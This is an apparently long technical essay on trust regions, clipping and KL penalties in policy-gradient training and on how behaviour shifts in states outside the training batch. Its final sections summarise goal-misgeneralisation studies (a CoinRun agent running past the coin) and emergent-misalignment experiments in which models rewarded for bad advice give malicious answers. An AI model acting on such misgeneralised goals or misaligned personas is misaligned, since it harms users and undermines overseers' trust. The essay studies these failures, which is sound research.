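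Their replacement, DPPO, can test the change in the sampled token's probability instead of the ratio, so it detects the fall from 0.99 to 0.80. In their experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, DPPO trained more stably and scored higher than the ratio-based baselines. Like PPO, DPPO only sets a token's gradient to zero once the change is too large, so updates from other tokens can still change that token's probability.

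Other current variants adjust the clipping range. In *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) set limits for single-token ratios at 0.2 below 1 and 0.28 above it. For whole responses, they follow GSPO, which clips the geometric mean of the token ratios, and for one of their models they set limits of 0.003 below 1 and up to 0.005 above it. Since $1.005^{1000} \approx 147$, a response of 1,000 tokens can still become 147 times as likely before clipping affects it. Their method gives the widest limit to correct responses that are rare within their group, because those carry the most information and reach a fixed limit first. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* classifies PPO, DAPO, DPPO and several relatives by which divergence they estimate and how. The methods differ in which sampled tokens lose their gradient, and none covers a context that is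 missing from the sample.

### Bounds for finite responses

TRPO's bound is useless at $\gamma = 1$, so Qi and colleagues derive two bounds for responses of at most $T$ tokens:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge L' - 2\xi T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2,$$

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge L' - 4\xi\,\bar D.$$

Here $L'$ is the gain that the surrogate predicts, $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward, $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation in any context, and $\bar D$ is the total variation summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over the old policy's responses.

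The predicted gain is the average of the reward times the sum of $(r_t - 1)$ over the response. By the identity for total variation, it can't exceed $2\xi\bar D$, which is at most $2\xi T D_{\max}$, so the first bound can guarantee an improvement only if $D_{\max} < 1/(T-1)$. For responses of 1,000 tokens, this means the total variation can't exceed about 0.001 in any context. The fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is 190 times as large. The second bound can never guarantee an improvement, because its penalty is always at least twice the predicted gain, but it does limit how far the return might fall. Qi and colleagues use it to justify controlling divergence token by token, and it does justify this as protection against a large loss. Both bounds concern the return on training prompts.

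### Dropping whole responses

Li and colleagues propose a stricter check in *Trust Region Masking*. Their algorithm goes through five steps:

1. The software that generates the responses stores the scores it gave to every token in the vocabulary.
2. The training software computes its own scores for the same text.
3. From the two sets of scores, the algorithm calculates the exact KL in every context of each response.
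4. If the KL exceeds a threshold $\delta$ in any context, the whole response drops out of the gradient.
5. The algorithm takes a gradient step on the remaining responses, dividing by the size of the full batch.

Dropping only the mismatched token would leave the two policies as different as before, and an early mismatch affects every context that follows it. Clipping also has no effect when numerical differences between the two programs make a token's ratio very large and its advantage is negative, so PPO takes a large step in response to noise.

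The algorithm compares the policies before the gradient step and does not check the policy afterwards. If the policy has moved too far, it loses training data, but no term pulls it back.

For a response of 4,096 tokens and a KL of at most 0.0001 in every context, the classical bound on the surrogate's error is

$$T(T-1)\,\delta = 4096 \times 4095 \times 0.0001 \approx 1677,$$

while the reward can't exceed 1. The new bounds are far tighter. If the KL summed over a whole response is 0.01 on average, they bring the error down to 8.2, and direct measurements of the total variation bring it down to 4.1. That is about 400 times better than the classical bound, and the paper calls the result non-vacuous. Yet 4.1 is still more than four times the maximum reward. To certify an improvement, the surrogate would have to predict a gain of over 4.1 on a reward between 0 and 1. A simpler argument gives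 more at these settings, because a summed KL of 0.01 already implies that the expected reward changes by at most 0.071.

The method worked well in practice when Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using different software for generation and training. PPO's clipping widened the gap between the two programs' probabilities and lowered the score. Masking at a maximum KL of 0.05, or at a mean of 0.001 per token, kept the gap bounded while the score improved. When the thresholds were doubled, each failed alone, but the two worked together. The maximum of 0.05 is 500 times the value in the numerical example, and would raise the formula's result from 8.2 to 183. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain the stability seen in the experiment.

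The guarantee also requires the KL to be at most $\delta$ in *all* contexts that the policy can reach, including those missing from the batch, and masking can't enforce this. The same paper proves that a small average KL doesn't imply a small maximum. A rejected response disproves the condition, but a batch can pass without rejections even when the condition fails. If one response in a thousand contains a violation, this happens with 60% of batches of 512 responses. Ten thousand accepted responses in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 responses in 10,000 contain violations, but not how large the KL is in those responses.

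By Li and colleagues' analysis, the condition holds only if the algorithm rejects nothing, so an acceptance rate of 70% shows that it fails. Yet they recommend a rate above 70% as a sign that it holds. They also give a bound that doesn't require the condition but subtracts the rejection rate from the guaranteed gain. With a reward of at most 1, a rejection rate of 30% lowers the guaranteed gain by 0.3, before the bound's other penalties.

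Even if the condition held everywhere, it would cover only reachable contexts, which excludes every context that begins with a prompt training never draws.

### Small steps add up

TRPO, PPO and masking all compare the new policy with a recent one, so each batch brings a fresh allowance. Suppose the robot draws its speed from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. Moving the mean by $d$ standard deviations causes a KL of $d^2/2$, so a limit of 0.01 allows a move of 0.14. After 200 such moves in the same direction, the mean has shifted by 28 standard deviations, and the KL from the starting policy is

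$$\frac{28.3^2}{2} \approx 400 \text{ nats}.$$

If the updates all move the mean in the same direction, as they will while the reward keeps favouring higher speeds, the total KL grows as the square of the number of updates. If each update moved the mean up or down at random, it would typically end up about 2 standard deviations from where it started, at an average KL of 2 nats.

A preference between two actions can reverse much sooner. Reversing a 99-to-1 preference in one update requires a KL divergence of 4.5 nats, but it takes only about 20 updates of 0.01 nats each. Each of those updates would stay within the limit even if this were the only state in the batch.

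Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, analyse trust regions for teams of language models that take turns in a shared conversation. Training updates one model at a time, and each update changes the conversations that the others see. If update $k$ has a KL limit $\delta_k$, the bound on the total shift in the visitation distribution is proportional to $\sum_k \sqrt{\delta_k}$, so it grows with each update. Reusing old conversations for later updates makes the penalty in the paper's improvement bound grow as the square of the number of models. Collecting new conversations after every update reduces this to linear growth. The new conversations keep the surrogate accurate for the current team, but they don't bring the team back toward its starting point.

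### The penalty toward a reference model

A *reference model* is a fixed copy of the language model, usually from the start of reinforcement learning. The penalty subtracts a multiple of the KL from this copy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\;y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\sum_x P(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

$R$ is the reward, $P(x)$ is the probability that training draws prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The PPO paper also tested a KL penalty, but that one penalized divergence from the policy before each update, so the policy could still drift over many updates, as it can with clipping.

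Because the reference stays fixed, the KL penalty grows with the policy's total drift from it. Suppose the reward rises by 0.1 for every standard deviation that the robot's mean speed moves. With $\beta = 0.05$, the best shift, $m$ standard deviations, maximises $0.1m - 0.05\,m^2/2$, which gives $m = 2$. Training settles there, at a KL of 2 nats, however many updates follow. With $\beta = 0.001$, the best shift is 100 standard deviations, so a penalty this weak would not have prevented a move of 28. If the trainers periodically replace the reference with a newer model, drift can accumulate again.

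For prompts that training does draw, the penalty has a useful property. Its exact optimum is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Jia and colleagues derive the same exponential form for a limit relative to the old policy. The prompt's probability doesn't appear in the formula because it scales the prompt's contributions to the reward and the penalty equally. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL from the reference is at most $1/\beta$ for every training prompt. For $\beta = 0.05$, this bound is 20 nats per response. It is loose, but it doesn't grow as the prompt becomes rarer, whereas a limit $\delta$ on the average KL allows a prompt with probability $p$ a KL of up to $\delta/p$.

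Training only approximates this optimum. The algorithm estimates the penalty from the current model's responses to the prompts in the batch, typically by averaging $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the sampled tokens. A rare context that hasn't come up in training adds nothing to this estimate, so the model may be far from the optimum there. The objective has no term for a prompt with $P(x) = 0$, so it doesn't depend on how the model responds to that prompt.

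For example, suppose the three-state robot's original policy is the reference, $\beta = 0.05$, and the advantages stay fixed throughout training. The optimum then has a logit of 0 in A and 4 in B, so the robot stops in B 98% of the time, with a KL there of 0.60 nats. Only $\theta = (0, 40)$ gives these logits, so the logit at the glass door is 40 and the robot almost always stops there. The penalty keeps the door's logit finite, because its terms for A and B together fix both parameters. But it also holds A's logit at zero, so the whole change in B has to come from the glass parameter. Under plain gradient ascent without the penalty, the door's logit would be only about 0.4 when B's reached 4. The penalty's effect at the door therefore depends on how the network connects the door to A and B.

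Several recent recipes omit the KL penalty toward a reference model. The objectives printed by Qi and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues contain no term for a reference model. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* also has no such term in its own objective or in the DAPO (2025) objective it reproduces. Xie and colleagues keep a KL penalty but measure it from the current model, so it limits single updates and not the total drift. These papers are weak evidence about how companies train general-purpose assistants, because they all concentrate on mathematics, programming or logic, and because training code can include a term that the printed objective leaves out. But if a recipe follows the printed objective, nothing in it limits the total change over a training run, even on the training prompts.

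## What decides how behaviour changes in states outside the batch?

How much behaviour changes in an unvisited state depends on how far the parameters move and how strongly the network links that state to the states in the batch. Trust regions, clipping and KL penalties don't measure this change. For a small step, a single formula relates the change to both factors.

### The first-order formula

Take an unvisited state $u$ and an action $a$. If an update adds a small vector $\Delta$ to the parameters, then

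$$\ln\pi_{\text{new}}(a|u)-\ln\pi_{\text{old}}(a|u)\;\approx\;\psi(u,a)\cdot\Delta,$$

where $\psi(u,a)$ is the gradient of the action's log-probability, as in the natural-gradient formulas. A plain policy-gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ sets $\Delta$ to $\eta$ times the batch average of $A_n\,\psi(s_n,a_n)$. Substituting this gives

$$\psi(u,a)\cdot\Delta=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}A_n\,K_n,\qquad K_n=\psi(u,a)\cdot\psi(s_n,a_n).$$

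$K_n$ is a similarity score called the *neural tangent kernel*. If it is positive, making the sampled action more likely in $s_n$ also makes $a$ more likely in $u$. If it is negative, $a$ becomes less likely, and if it is zero, the sample has no effect on $u$. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) derives the matching formula for networks that output a single action instead of probabilities.

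The advantages in the sum come from the batch, and the kernel comes from the network. No reward at $u$ enters the formula, so the policy changes there whether or not the change helps. To leading order, the KL at $u$ is half the average squared change in log-probability, so the formula also gives this KL, which a trust region leaves out.

Other optimisers use different kernels. A natural-gradient step uses $\psi(u,a)^\top F^{-1}\psi(s_n,a_n)$, which explains how a step within its limit could change the policy so much at the hospital's glass door. Adam similarly changes the kernel by rescaling each parameter separately. The formula describes one small step, but PPO takes hundreds per batch, so the total change at $u$ is a sum of many such terms, with the kernel changing along the way.

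### A lookup table and a shared network

Suppose a batch contains a single state, a corridor blocked by a cardboard box. The robot stops half the time and drives on half the time. Stopping is slightly better, with an advantage of +0.1, compared with −0.1 for driving on. The training building has no wheelchairs, but in the hospital the robot may encounter a corridor blocked by one. In each case below, the learning rate is set so that the update raises the logit for stopping at the box by 0.4, which raises the probability of stopping there from 0.50 to 0.60.

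A lookup table has one parameter per state, so the box has features $(1,0)$ and the wheelchair has features $(0,1)$. When both actions have a probability of one half, the kernel for stopping in the two states is 0.25 times the inner product of their features. That product is zero, so an update at the box doesn't change behaviour at the wheelchair.

Now suppose the policy uses the same three features in both states, recording whether an obstacle, cardboard and metal are present. The box becomes $(1,1,0)$ and the wheelchair $(1,0,1)$. The kernel is $0.25\times2=0.5$ between the box and itself and $0.25\times1=0.25$ between the box and the wheelchair, so the wheelchair's logit moves half as far as the box's. If the first feature instead measures how much of the camera image the obstacle fills, a wheelchair close to the robot might be $(3,0,1)$. The kernel between the box and the wheelchair is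 then $0.25\times3=0.75$, and behaviour changes more at the wheelchair than at the box.

| Policy | Kernel, box with wheelchair | Logit change at the box | Logit change at the wheelchair | P(stop) at the wheelchair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Shared features | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Shared features, wheelchair close up | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

Stopping more often for wheelchairs is a good result, and this kind of generalisation is the reason for using a network. But if the box is empty and pushing it aside saves time, the two advantages swap signs. With the same kernel, the probability of stopping at the wheelchair then falls to 0.45 (second row).

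### Churn in value-based agents

The formula doesn't determine how large the kernel is in a real network. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how behaviour changes outside the batch in agents that learn to play Atari games without a trust region. These agents estimate a value for every action and normally take the one with the highest value, the greedy action.

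Schaul and colleagues tested two agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 games with three runs per game. Both agents keep an older copy of their network. When the copy was exactly one update behind, the researchers compared its greedy actions with those of the current network on states from the agent's stored experience. DoubleDQN stores a million transitions and trains on 32 at a time, so nearly all of the tested states were outside the batch.

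A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. At roughly 10% of states per update, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action a million times in the average state. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

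They then looked for the cause. Churn stayed high when they trained on a fixed stream of data, and when they replaced the agent's moving learning targets with observed returns. It fell dramatically when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. On a small task called Catch, using function approximation instead of a lookup table was the factor most strongly correlated with churn. Their explanation is that churn requires both noisy updates and a nonlinear function whose outputs each update can change in every state.

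The kernel formula fits this account. If $N$ samples have about the same kernel value with $u$ and their advantage errors are independent, the combined effect of the errors shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. R2D2's batches contain 2,560 steps, 80 times as many as DoubleDQN's. With independent errors, that alone would cut the noise by a factor of about nine, but R2D2's churn was only a third lower. The errors aren't independent, because the steps come in sequences of 80 from the same game, and the two agents also differ in network and optimiser.

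These percentages overstate how much a trust-region policy would change. If two actions have values of 0.500 and 0.501, a tiny update can reverse their order. The greedy policy then switches completely, with a total variation of 1, while a policy that chose each action about half the time would barely change. Schaul and colleagues found less churn in agents trained in a way that widened the gaps between action values. In Catch, after the agent had learned the task, most remaining changes occurred in states where several actions were equally good, and changes in critical states became steadily rarer. A digit classifier also churned much less. Its label for an average test image changed about ten times over 1,000 to 10,000 updates, or 0.1% to 1% per update.

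### Churn within a PPO update

Tang and Berseth define churn as the average change in a network's output on a reference set that shares no data with the training batch. In PPO, churn can affect even states in the larger batch of collected experience, because each gradient step uses only part of it. Their PPO agent collects 2,048 steps, divides them into 32 minibatches and goes through them ten times. Each state is therefore used in ten of the 320 gradient steps, and the other 310 can change behaviour there only through the kernel.

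If those steps carry a ratio past its clipping limit, clipping doesn't pull it back. Tang and Berseth write that PPO "could silently violate the trust region for other states", including ones it has already updated.

On four simulated robot tasks, PPO showed clear churn, which faded as the training code lowered the learning rate. Widening the networks by factors of up to 16 increased churn and lowered the return. A possible explanation is that the kernel is a sum over parameters, so a wider network adds terms to it. Dividing the learning rate by the square root of the widening factor reduced the drop in return.

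When Tang and Berseth added a penalty on churn, the return improved on most tasks, so at least some of the churn was harmful. Their measure for PPO was the distance between the network's outputs before and after updates, so it doesn't show how often probability ratios left the clipping range. The tested states came from the agents' own experience, and behaviour could change by a larger or smaller amount in states that occur only in deployment.

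### When features collapse

The kernel depends on the features a network has learned, and training can make those features worse. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, with five runs per setting. They tracked the *feature rank*, the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer. A low rank means the network represents different states in nearly the same way.

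The rank declined in five of the six games. On the robot tasks, it declined in seven of the eight combinations of task and artificial neuron type. Performance collapsed in three games and three robot tasks. More passes over each batch made the collapse happen earlier. Around a collapse, the probability ratios that were below the clipping range fell far below it.

Moalla and colleagues explain this with a network that has a single working feature. In the robot example, that feature could be 1 at the box and 3 at a second obstacle, with both in the batch. Stopping is the better action in both places, and its probability starts at 0.50. The second obstacle reaches 0.60 first, at a ratio of 1.2, and its samples stop contributing. The samples from the box keep raising the probability in both places until it reaches 0.60 at the box. By then the odds of stopping at the second obstacle have risen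 to $1.5^3\approx3.4$, which is a probability of 0.77 and a ratio of 1.54. If the feature were −1 at the second obstacle instead, the samples from each obstacle would lower the probability of stopping at the other.

PPO applies clipping to each state separately. Moalla and colleagues point out that this assumes the gradients of different states are roughly orthogonal. As the feature rank falls, the gradients align and the assumption fails. In a full collapse, every neuron in the last hidden layer outputs zero, so the policy depends only on constant terms and gives the same action probabilities in every state. Any further change to the policy then affects all states, including those that training has never visited.

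Moalla and colleagues found no significant correlation between feature quality and the size of the ratio violations while the features were still rich. Poor features therefore explain why clipping fails around a collapse, but not the ordinary violations that others have measured in healthy networks. Moalla and colleagues used small networks without normalisation layers, and they leave open whether the result carries over to transformers, the architecture behind language models.

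### RL's Razor

For language models, the best evidence about behaviour away from the training data comes from research on *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. Prompts from the old tasks are states that this training does not visit. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that the KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets on the old ones. If this held for every unvisited state, limiting the KL divergence on the batch would indirectly limit changes in behaviour elsewhere.

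Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt, without a KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested the language models on six benchmarks of unrelated abilities, including common-sense questions and programming. At equal performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning lost much less of their old abilities than models trained with SFT.

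One experiment on the cause of forgetting used a small image classifier that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. Further training used only the digits, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. A quadratic function of $\mathrm{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{trained})$, measured on digit images, explained 96% of the variance in forgetting on clothing. Models trained with reinforcement learning and models trained on either of two sets of labels all fell on the same curve. The fit was weaker for the language models, at $R^2=0.71$.

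Other measures predicted forgetting less well in the small network. KL with the new model as its first argument reached 0.93, and total variation reached 0.80. The size of the parameter change reached between 0.34 and 0.58, depending on how Shenfeld and colleagues measured it. The version weighted by the Fisher matrix of the old task should approximate the KL on that task, but it reached only 0.58, probably because the models moved too far for the quadratic approximation to hold.

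An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues supports the idea that the answers a model learns matter more than the algorithm used to train it. They calculated which correct labels for the digits would require the smallest KL, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that policy-gradient learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the perfect policy closest to the starting one. Suppose the classifier sees a 4 and originally gives "4" a probability of 0.5, the other even digits 0.3 together and the odd digits 0.2. The closest perfect policy raises "4" to 0.625 and the other even digits to 0.375, at a KL of 0.22 nats. Labels that are always "0", an answer with an original probability of 0.02, are just as correct, but matching them requires a KL of 3.9 nats. Both KL values are calculated with the new policy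 first, as in the theorem. With the original policy first, the order that predicted forgetting best, both are infinite, because a perfect policy rules out answers that the original one sometimes gave. The theorem therefore doesn't directly explain the best-fitting curve.

### Later tests of the claim

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. The tests for lost abilities included two safety datasets. SFT often caused large losses, while GRPO caused no noticeable ones.

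A KL penalty toward the original model had little effect on the balance of learning and forgetting. GRPO gave similar results with a coefficient of 0.05 and with no penalty, except for the Llama models on instruction following. This is consistent with the penalty's formula, which has no term for prompts outside training.

Chen and colleagues also trained the original model with SFT on its own correct answers, and the result is hard to reconcile with RL's Razor. A lemma in that paper shows that, among distributions containing only correct answers, the distribution of the model's own correct answers is closest to the original model, so learning it should cause little forgetting. Yet SFT caused significantly more forgetting than GRPO at a similar accuracy, so the training method mattered as well as the target distribution. A finite set of answers only approximates that distribution, and SFT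 needed a high learning rate to reach the same accuracy, so the trained models may have ended up far from the closest solution.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, dispute the broader claim that reinforcement learning resists forgetting. They trained vision-language models of three sizes on five tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the original model did poorly, because a model may have seen older benchmarks during pretraining and so retain those abilities more easily. On these tasks, standard reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting. GRPO's KL penalty slowed learning on new tasks without preventing the forgetting.

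Both findings can be right. Luo and colleagues mainly measured the loss of skills that a model had learned a few tasks earlier, while the other two papers measured abilities that the model had before the experiments. Skills from a short training run may be easier to overwrite than those from pretraining.

Luo and colleagues also apply the Pinsker bound for whole responses to the old task. If the KL on the old model's responses to old prompts sums to 0.01 per response on average, the expected reward on that task again changes by at most 0.071 of its range. Evaluating this guarantee requires data from the old task. Luo and colleagues argue that the KL on the new task can substitute for the KL on the old one only if the two tasks' prompts are similar enough.

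### Why the correlation is not a bound

To second order, one step $\Delta$ causes an average KL of $\frac12\Delta^\top F_{\text{new}}\Delta$ on the new task and $\frac12\Delta^\top F_{\text{old}}\Delta$ on the old one. Doubling the step multiplies both KLs by four, so the two will be strongly correlated across training runs that move in similar directions. Their ratio still depends on the direction of the step. In the three-state robot example, the ordinary and natural gradients caused the same average KL in the training states, but the KL at the glass door differed by a factor of more than ten thousand.

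Exceptions to the measured curves are also possible. An $R^2$ of 0.71 means the typical prediction error is still 54% of the typical spread in forgetting, since $\sqrt{0.29}\approx0.54$. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unexplained variation to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. This is plausible, but such noise is hard to separate from real differences between models.

Benchmark averages, like batch averages, can't reveal a large change in a rare state. A model could match the forgetting curve exactly and still reverse its behaviour on one prompt in 100,000.

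Someone who searches for a bad prompt looks for the largest change, whose size depends on how the changes are distributed across prompts. If the logits of a two-way choice shifted by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest shift among a million prompts would be about 0.5. That would move a 50–50 choice to 62–38, which is noticeable but far from a reversal. If a few prompts shifted much more than the rest, a search could find a reversal even though the average shift was the same. The experiments on forgetting measured averages, so they can't distinguish these two cases.

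### What restrains the change in practice

Smaller steps reduce the change per update, as the formula predicts and the fading churn in PPO suggests, but they can also slow learning. When Tang and Berseth halved the learning rate of TD3, a method for continuous control, its return on a walking task fell from 4,059 to 2,775. The same change raised DoubleDQN's score on both games they tried. The changes from small steps also add up in unvisited states if successive batches push behaviour there in the same direction.

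Shared features limit how far a change in behaviour spreads when the network represents unrelated situations differently. Reinforcement learning on mathematics left scores on the unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, which suggests that the effects on those prompts were mostly small or cancelled out. The same features spread a change to situations that the network represents as similar, such as the box and the wheelchair. Behaviour is therefore least protected in unvisited states that resemble training states but call for a different response.

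A sparse update, which changes few parameters, does not guarantee that behaviour in other states stays the same. Mukherjee and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a language model. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this effect in their own models to bfloat16, a number format with so few digits that rounding erases small updates. With a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. Even a truly sparse update can have a large effect elsewhere. For example, the natural-gradient step that changed the policy's behaviour at the glass door altered only one of its two parameters.

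A low-rank update changes a layer's weight matrix in only a few independent directions. If the change is $vw^\top$, an input $h$ produces an extra output of $v\,(w\cdot h)$, which is zero when $h$ is orthogonal to $w$ and can be large when $h$ has a large component along $w$. Low rank therefore restricts which states an update affects through that layer, but not how strongly it affects them. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank changes under every algorithm they tested, so low rank can't explain why reinforcement learning forgot less in their experiments.

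The factor with the best experimental support is whether training uses on-policy data, meaning responses that the current model generates itself. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives on the science questions. The two that used on-policy responses caused less forgetting than the two that used fixed responses, whether or not the model also learned from wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that even SFT caused substantially less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of every pass through the data.

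One likely reason is the size of the gradient. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus the token's probability, so it is 99 times as large for a token with a probability of 0.01 as for one with a probability of 0.99. A model's own responses consist mostly of tokens to which it already assigns a high probability. Someone else's text contains more low-probability tokens, so training the model to imitate it causes larger steps.

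Even this protection depends on the model. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a policy with a single bell-shaped peak forgot slightly more under on-policy learning than under imitation. With two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, on-policy learning kept the old peak largely intact, while imitation lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old knowledge. Each peak in the second policy has its own position and width, so learning can move the new peak without moving the old one, much as one entry in a lookup table can change without affecting the others. On-policy data also change only the responses a model learns from, while the training set still determines the prompts. A model can't generate its own responses to prompts it never receives.

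## What follows for rare and deployment-only situations?

One argument that trust regions make training safer is that each update changes the policy only slightly, so its behaviour changes gradually in every situation. On this argument, dangerous behaviour would appear in milder forms first, and people who test the model between updates would notice it in time.

Parts of this argument are right, but each step depends on a condition that a trust region doesn't supply.

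### Small updates and early warnings

If the algorithm enforces the limit, the first step holds for the average KL over the states in the batch, but it doesn't hold for every situation. At the hospital's glass door, updates with the same average KL changed the robot's logit by as little as 0.03 and as much as 4.

A network's outputs vary continuously with its parameters, so a small enough parameter step changes behaviour only slightly in any given state, including states that training does not visit. But this follows from the size of the parameter step rather than from the trust region, and how small the step must be differs from state to state.

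Even gradual change can be hard to see. Suppose the robot at first drives into a shut glass door once in a million times, and each update raises the logit for driving on by 0.4. The robot drives into the door 1% of the time after 23 updates and more than half the time after 35. If testers put it in front of a glass door 100 times after each update, they will probably have seen a failure by the twentieth, which leaves them about 15 updates to react before it fails more than half the time. If each update instead raises the logit by 4, the failure rate is 0.3% after two updates, 14% after three and 90% after four, so the testers will probably see no failures until the rate has already reached 14%.

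Testers who read the logit directly would notice the trend from the first update, however rare the failure still was. So the argument works well for a situation that somebody tests, if the steps there are small and the measurement is sensitive. But the testers need a glass door to run the test, and if they know that, they can also put one in the training building.

### Two ways to go wrong

Behaviour in an unvisited state can fail for two reasons. The robot may stop at glass doors at first, but an update made for other reasons may destroy the habit without anyone noticing. Or it may never have stopped at them, and the bad behaviour persists because no update corrects it.

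A limit on how much training changes the robot's behaviour at the door would help with the first failure but not the second. If the robot drives into the glass half the time before training, it will still do so half the time after training with a perfectly enforced limit of zero. On training prompts, the penalty toward a reference model likewise pulls the model toward its starting behaviour, whether good or bad. The gradual-change argument covers only the first failure, because its premise is that the policy was safe to begin with.

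### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn something that works in every training state but fails elsewhere. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with agents trained with PPO.

The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, which is the only reward in the game. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of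 the level. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin still had some effect on its behaviour.

In a further test, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

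The study used PPO with the usual clipping range of 0.2, and the published settings include no KL penalty. It didn't vary the clipping, so it can't show what effect clipping had. There is reason to doubt that a tighter limit would have helped, because running to the end and running to the coin require practically the same actions on the training levels. The policies that do each can have almost no KL divergence between them on those levels, so a limit measured there can't favour the right one. A limit could affect which of the two the agent reaches first, but nobody has tested this.

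The CoinRun network began with random parameters and had no useful behaviour to lose, so it isn't an example of a safe policy that slowly goes bad. Training changed its behaviour on levels it had never seen, and it learned to move through them competently but towards the wrong goal. The second failure then followed, because no reward could correct this habit as long as every coin in training lay at the end of the level.

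Changing the training levels did correct the agent's habit of running past the coin. When just 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that spreading coins over only the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A 2% share of levels would barely affect an average KL, but those levels mattered because they were the only ones where running past the coin reduced the agent's reward.

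A little variety in training isn't always enough. In a maze game, the training levels always had the reward in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues scattered the reward over a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, although location no longer predicted the reward exactly. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had given no information about whether colour or shape mattered, so the network's own tendencies determined the choice.

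### Bad advice and bad character

Language models start reinforcement learning with a great deal of behaviour that they could lose, so they can show the first failure more clearly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning, to train GPT-4o to write insecure code. They found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called *emergent misalignment*.

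Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with reinforcement learning at OpenAI. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, and a version of it without safety training. The prompts asked for code or for advice on health, law or car maintenance. One model-based grader rewarded accurate answers and another rewarded inaccurate ones. The researchers tested both models on 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Both models scored 0% for misalignment before this training.

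The models rewarded for bad answers became increasingly misaligned during training, while those rewarded for good answers didn't. The effect was stronger in the version without safety training. In one run, which trained the standard o3-mini on health advice, training collapsed and no misalignment appeared. Wang and colleagues stopped counting results once a model became too incoherent, so the scores come from selected checkpoints. They don't give a KL setting when describing the runs, and they didn't compare runs with and without a KL limit.

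A reward is a single number, so it contains much less information than a complete bad answer to imitate. Wang and colleagues conclude that general misalignment must be easy for training to find, perhaps because the model already represents it. Their experiments on GPT-4o support this. They identified directions in the network's internal activity that became more active after training on bad advice. The most important of these is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activity suppressed them.

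The kernel from the first-order formula gives one possible explanation for this result. If the network uses the same persona feature for bad advice about brakes and for a malicious answer about ruling the world, then rewarding the bad advice makes the malicious answer more likely, even though no training prompt mentions rulers. A KL averaged over questions about cars doesn't measure this change, but a strict penalty on that KL could still weaken the effect by preventing the model from learning the bad advice.

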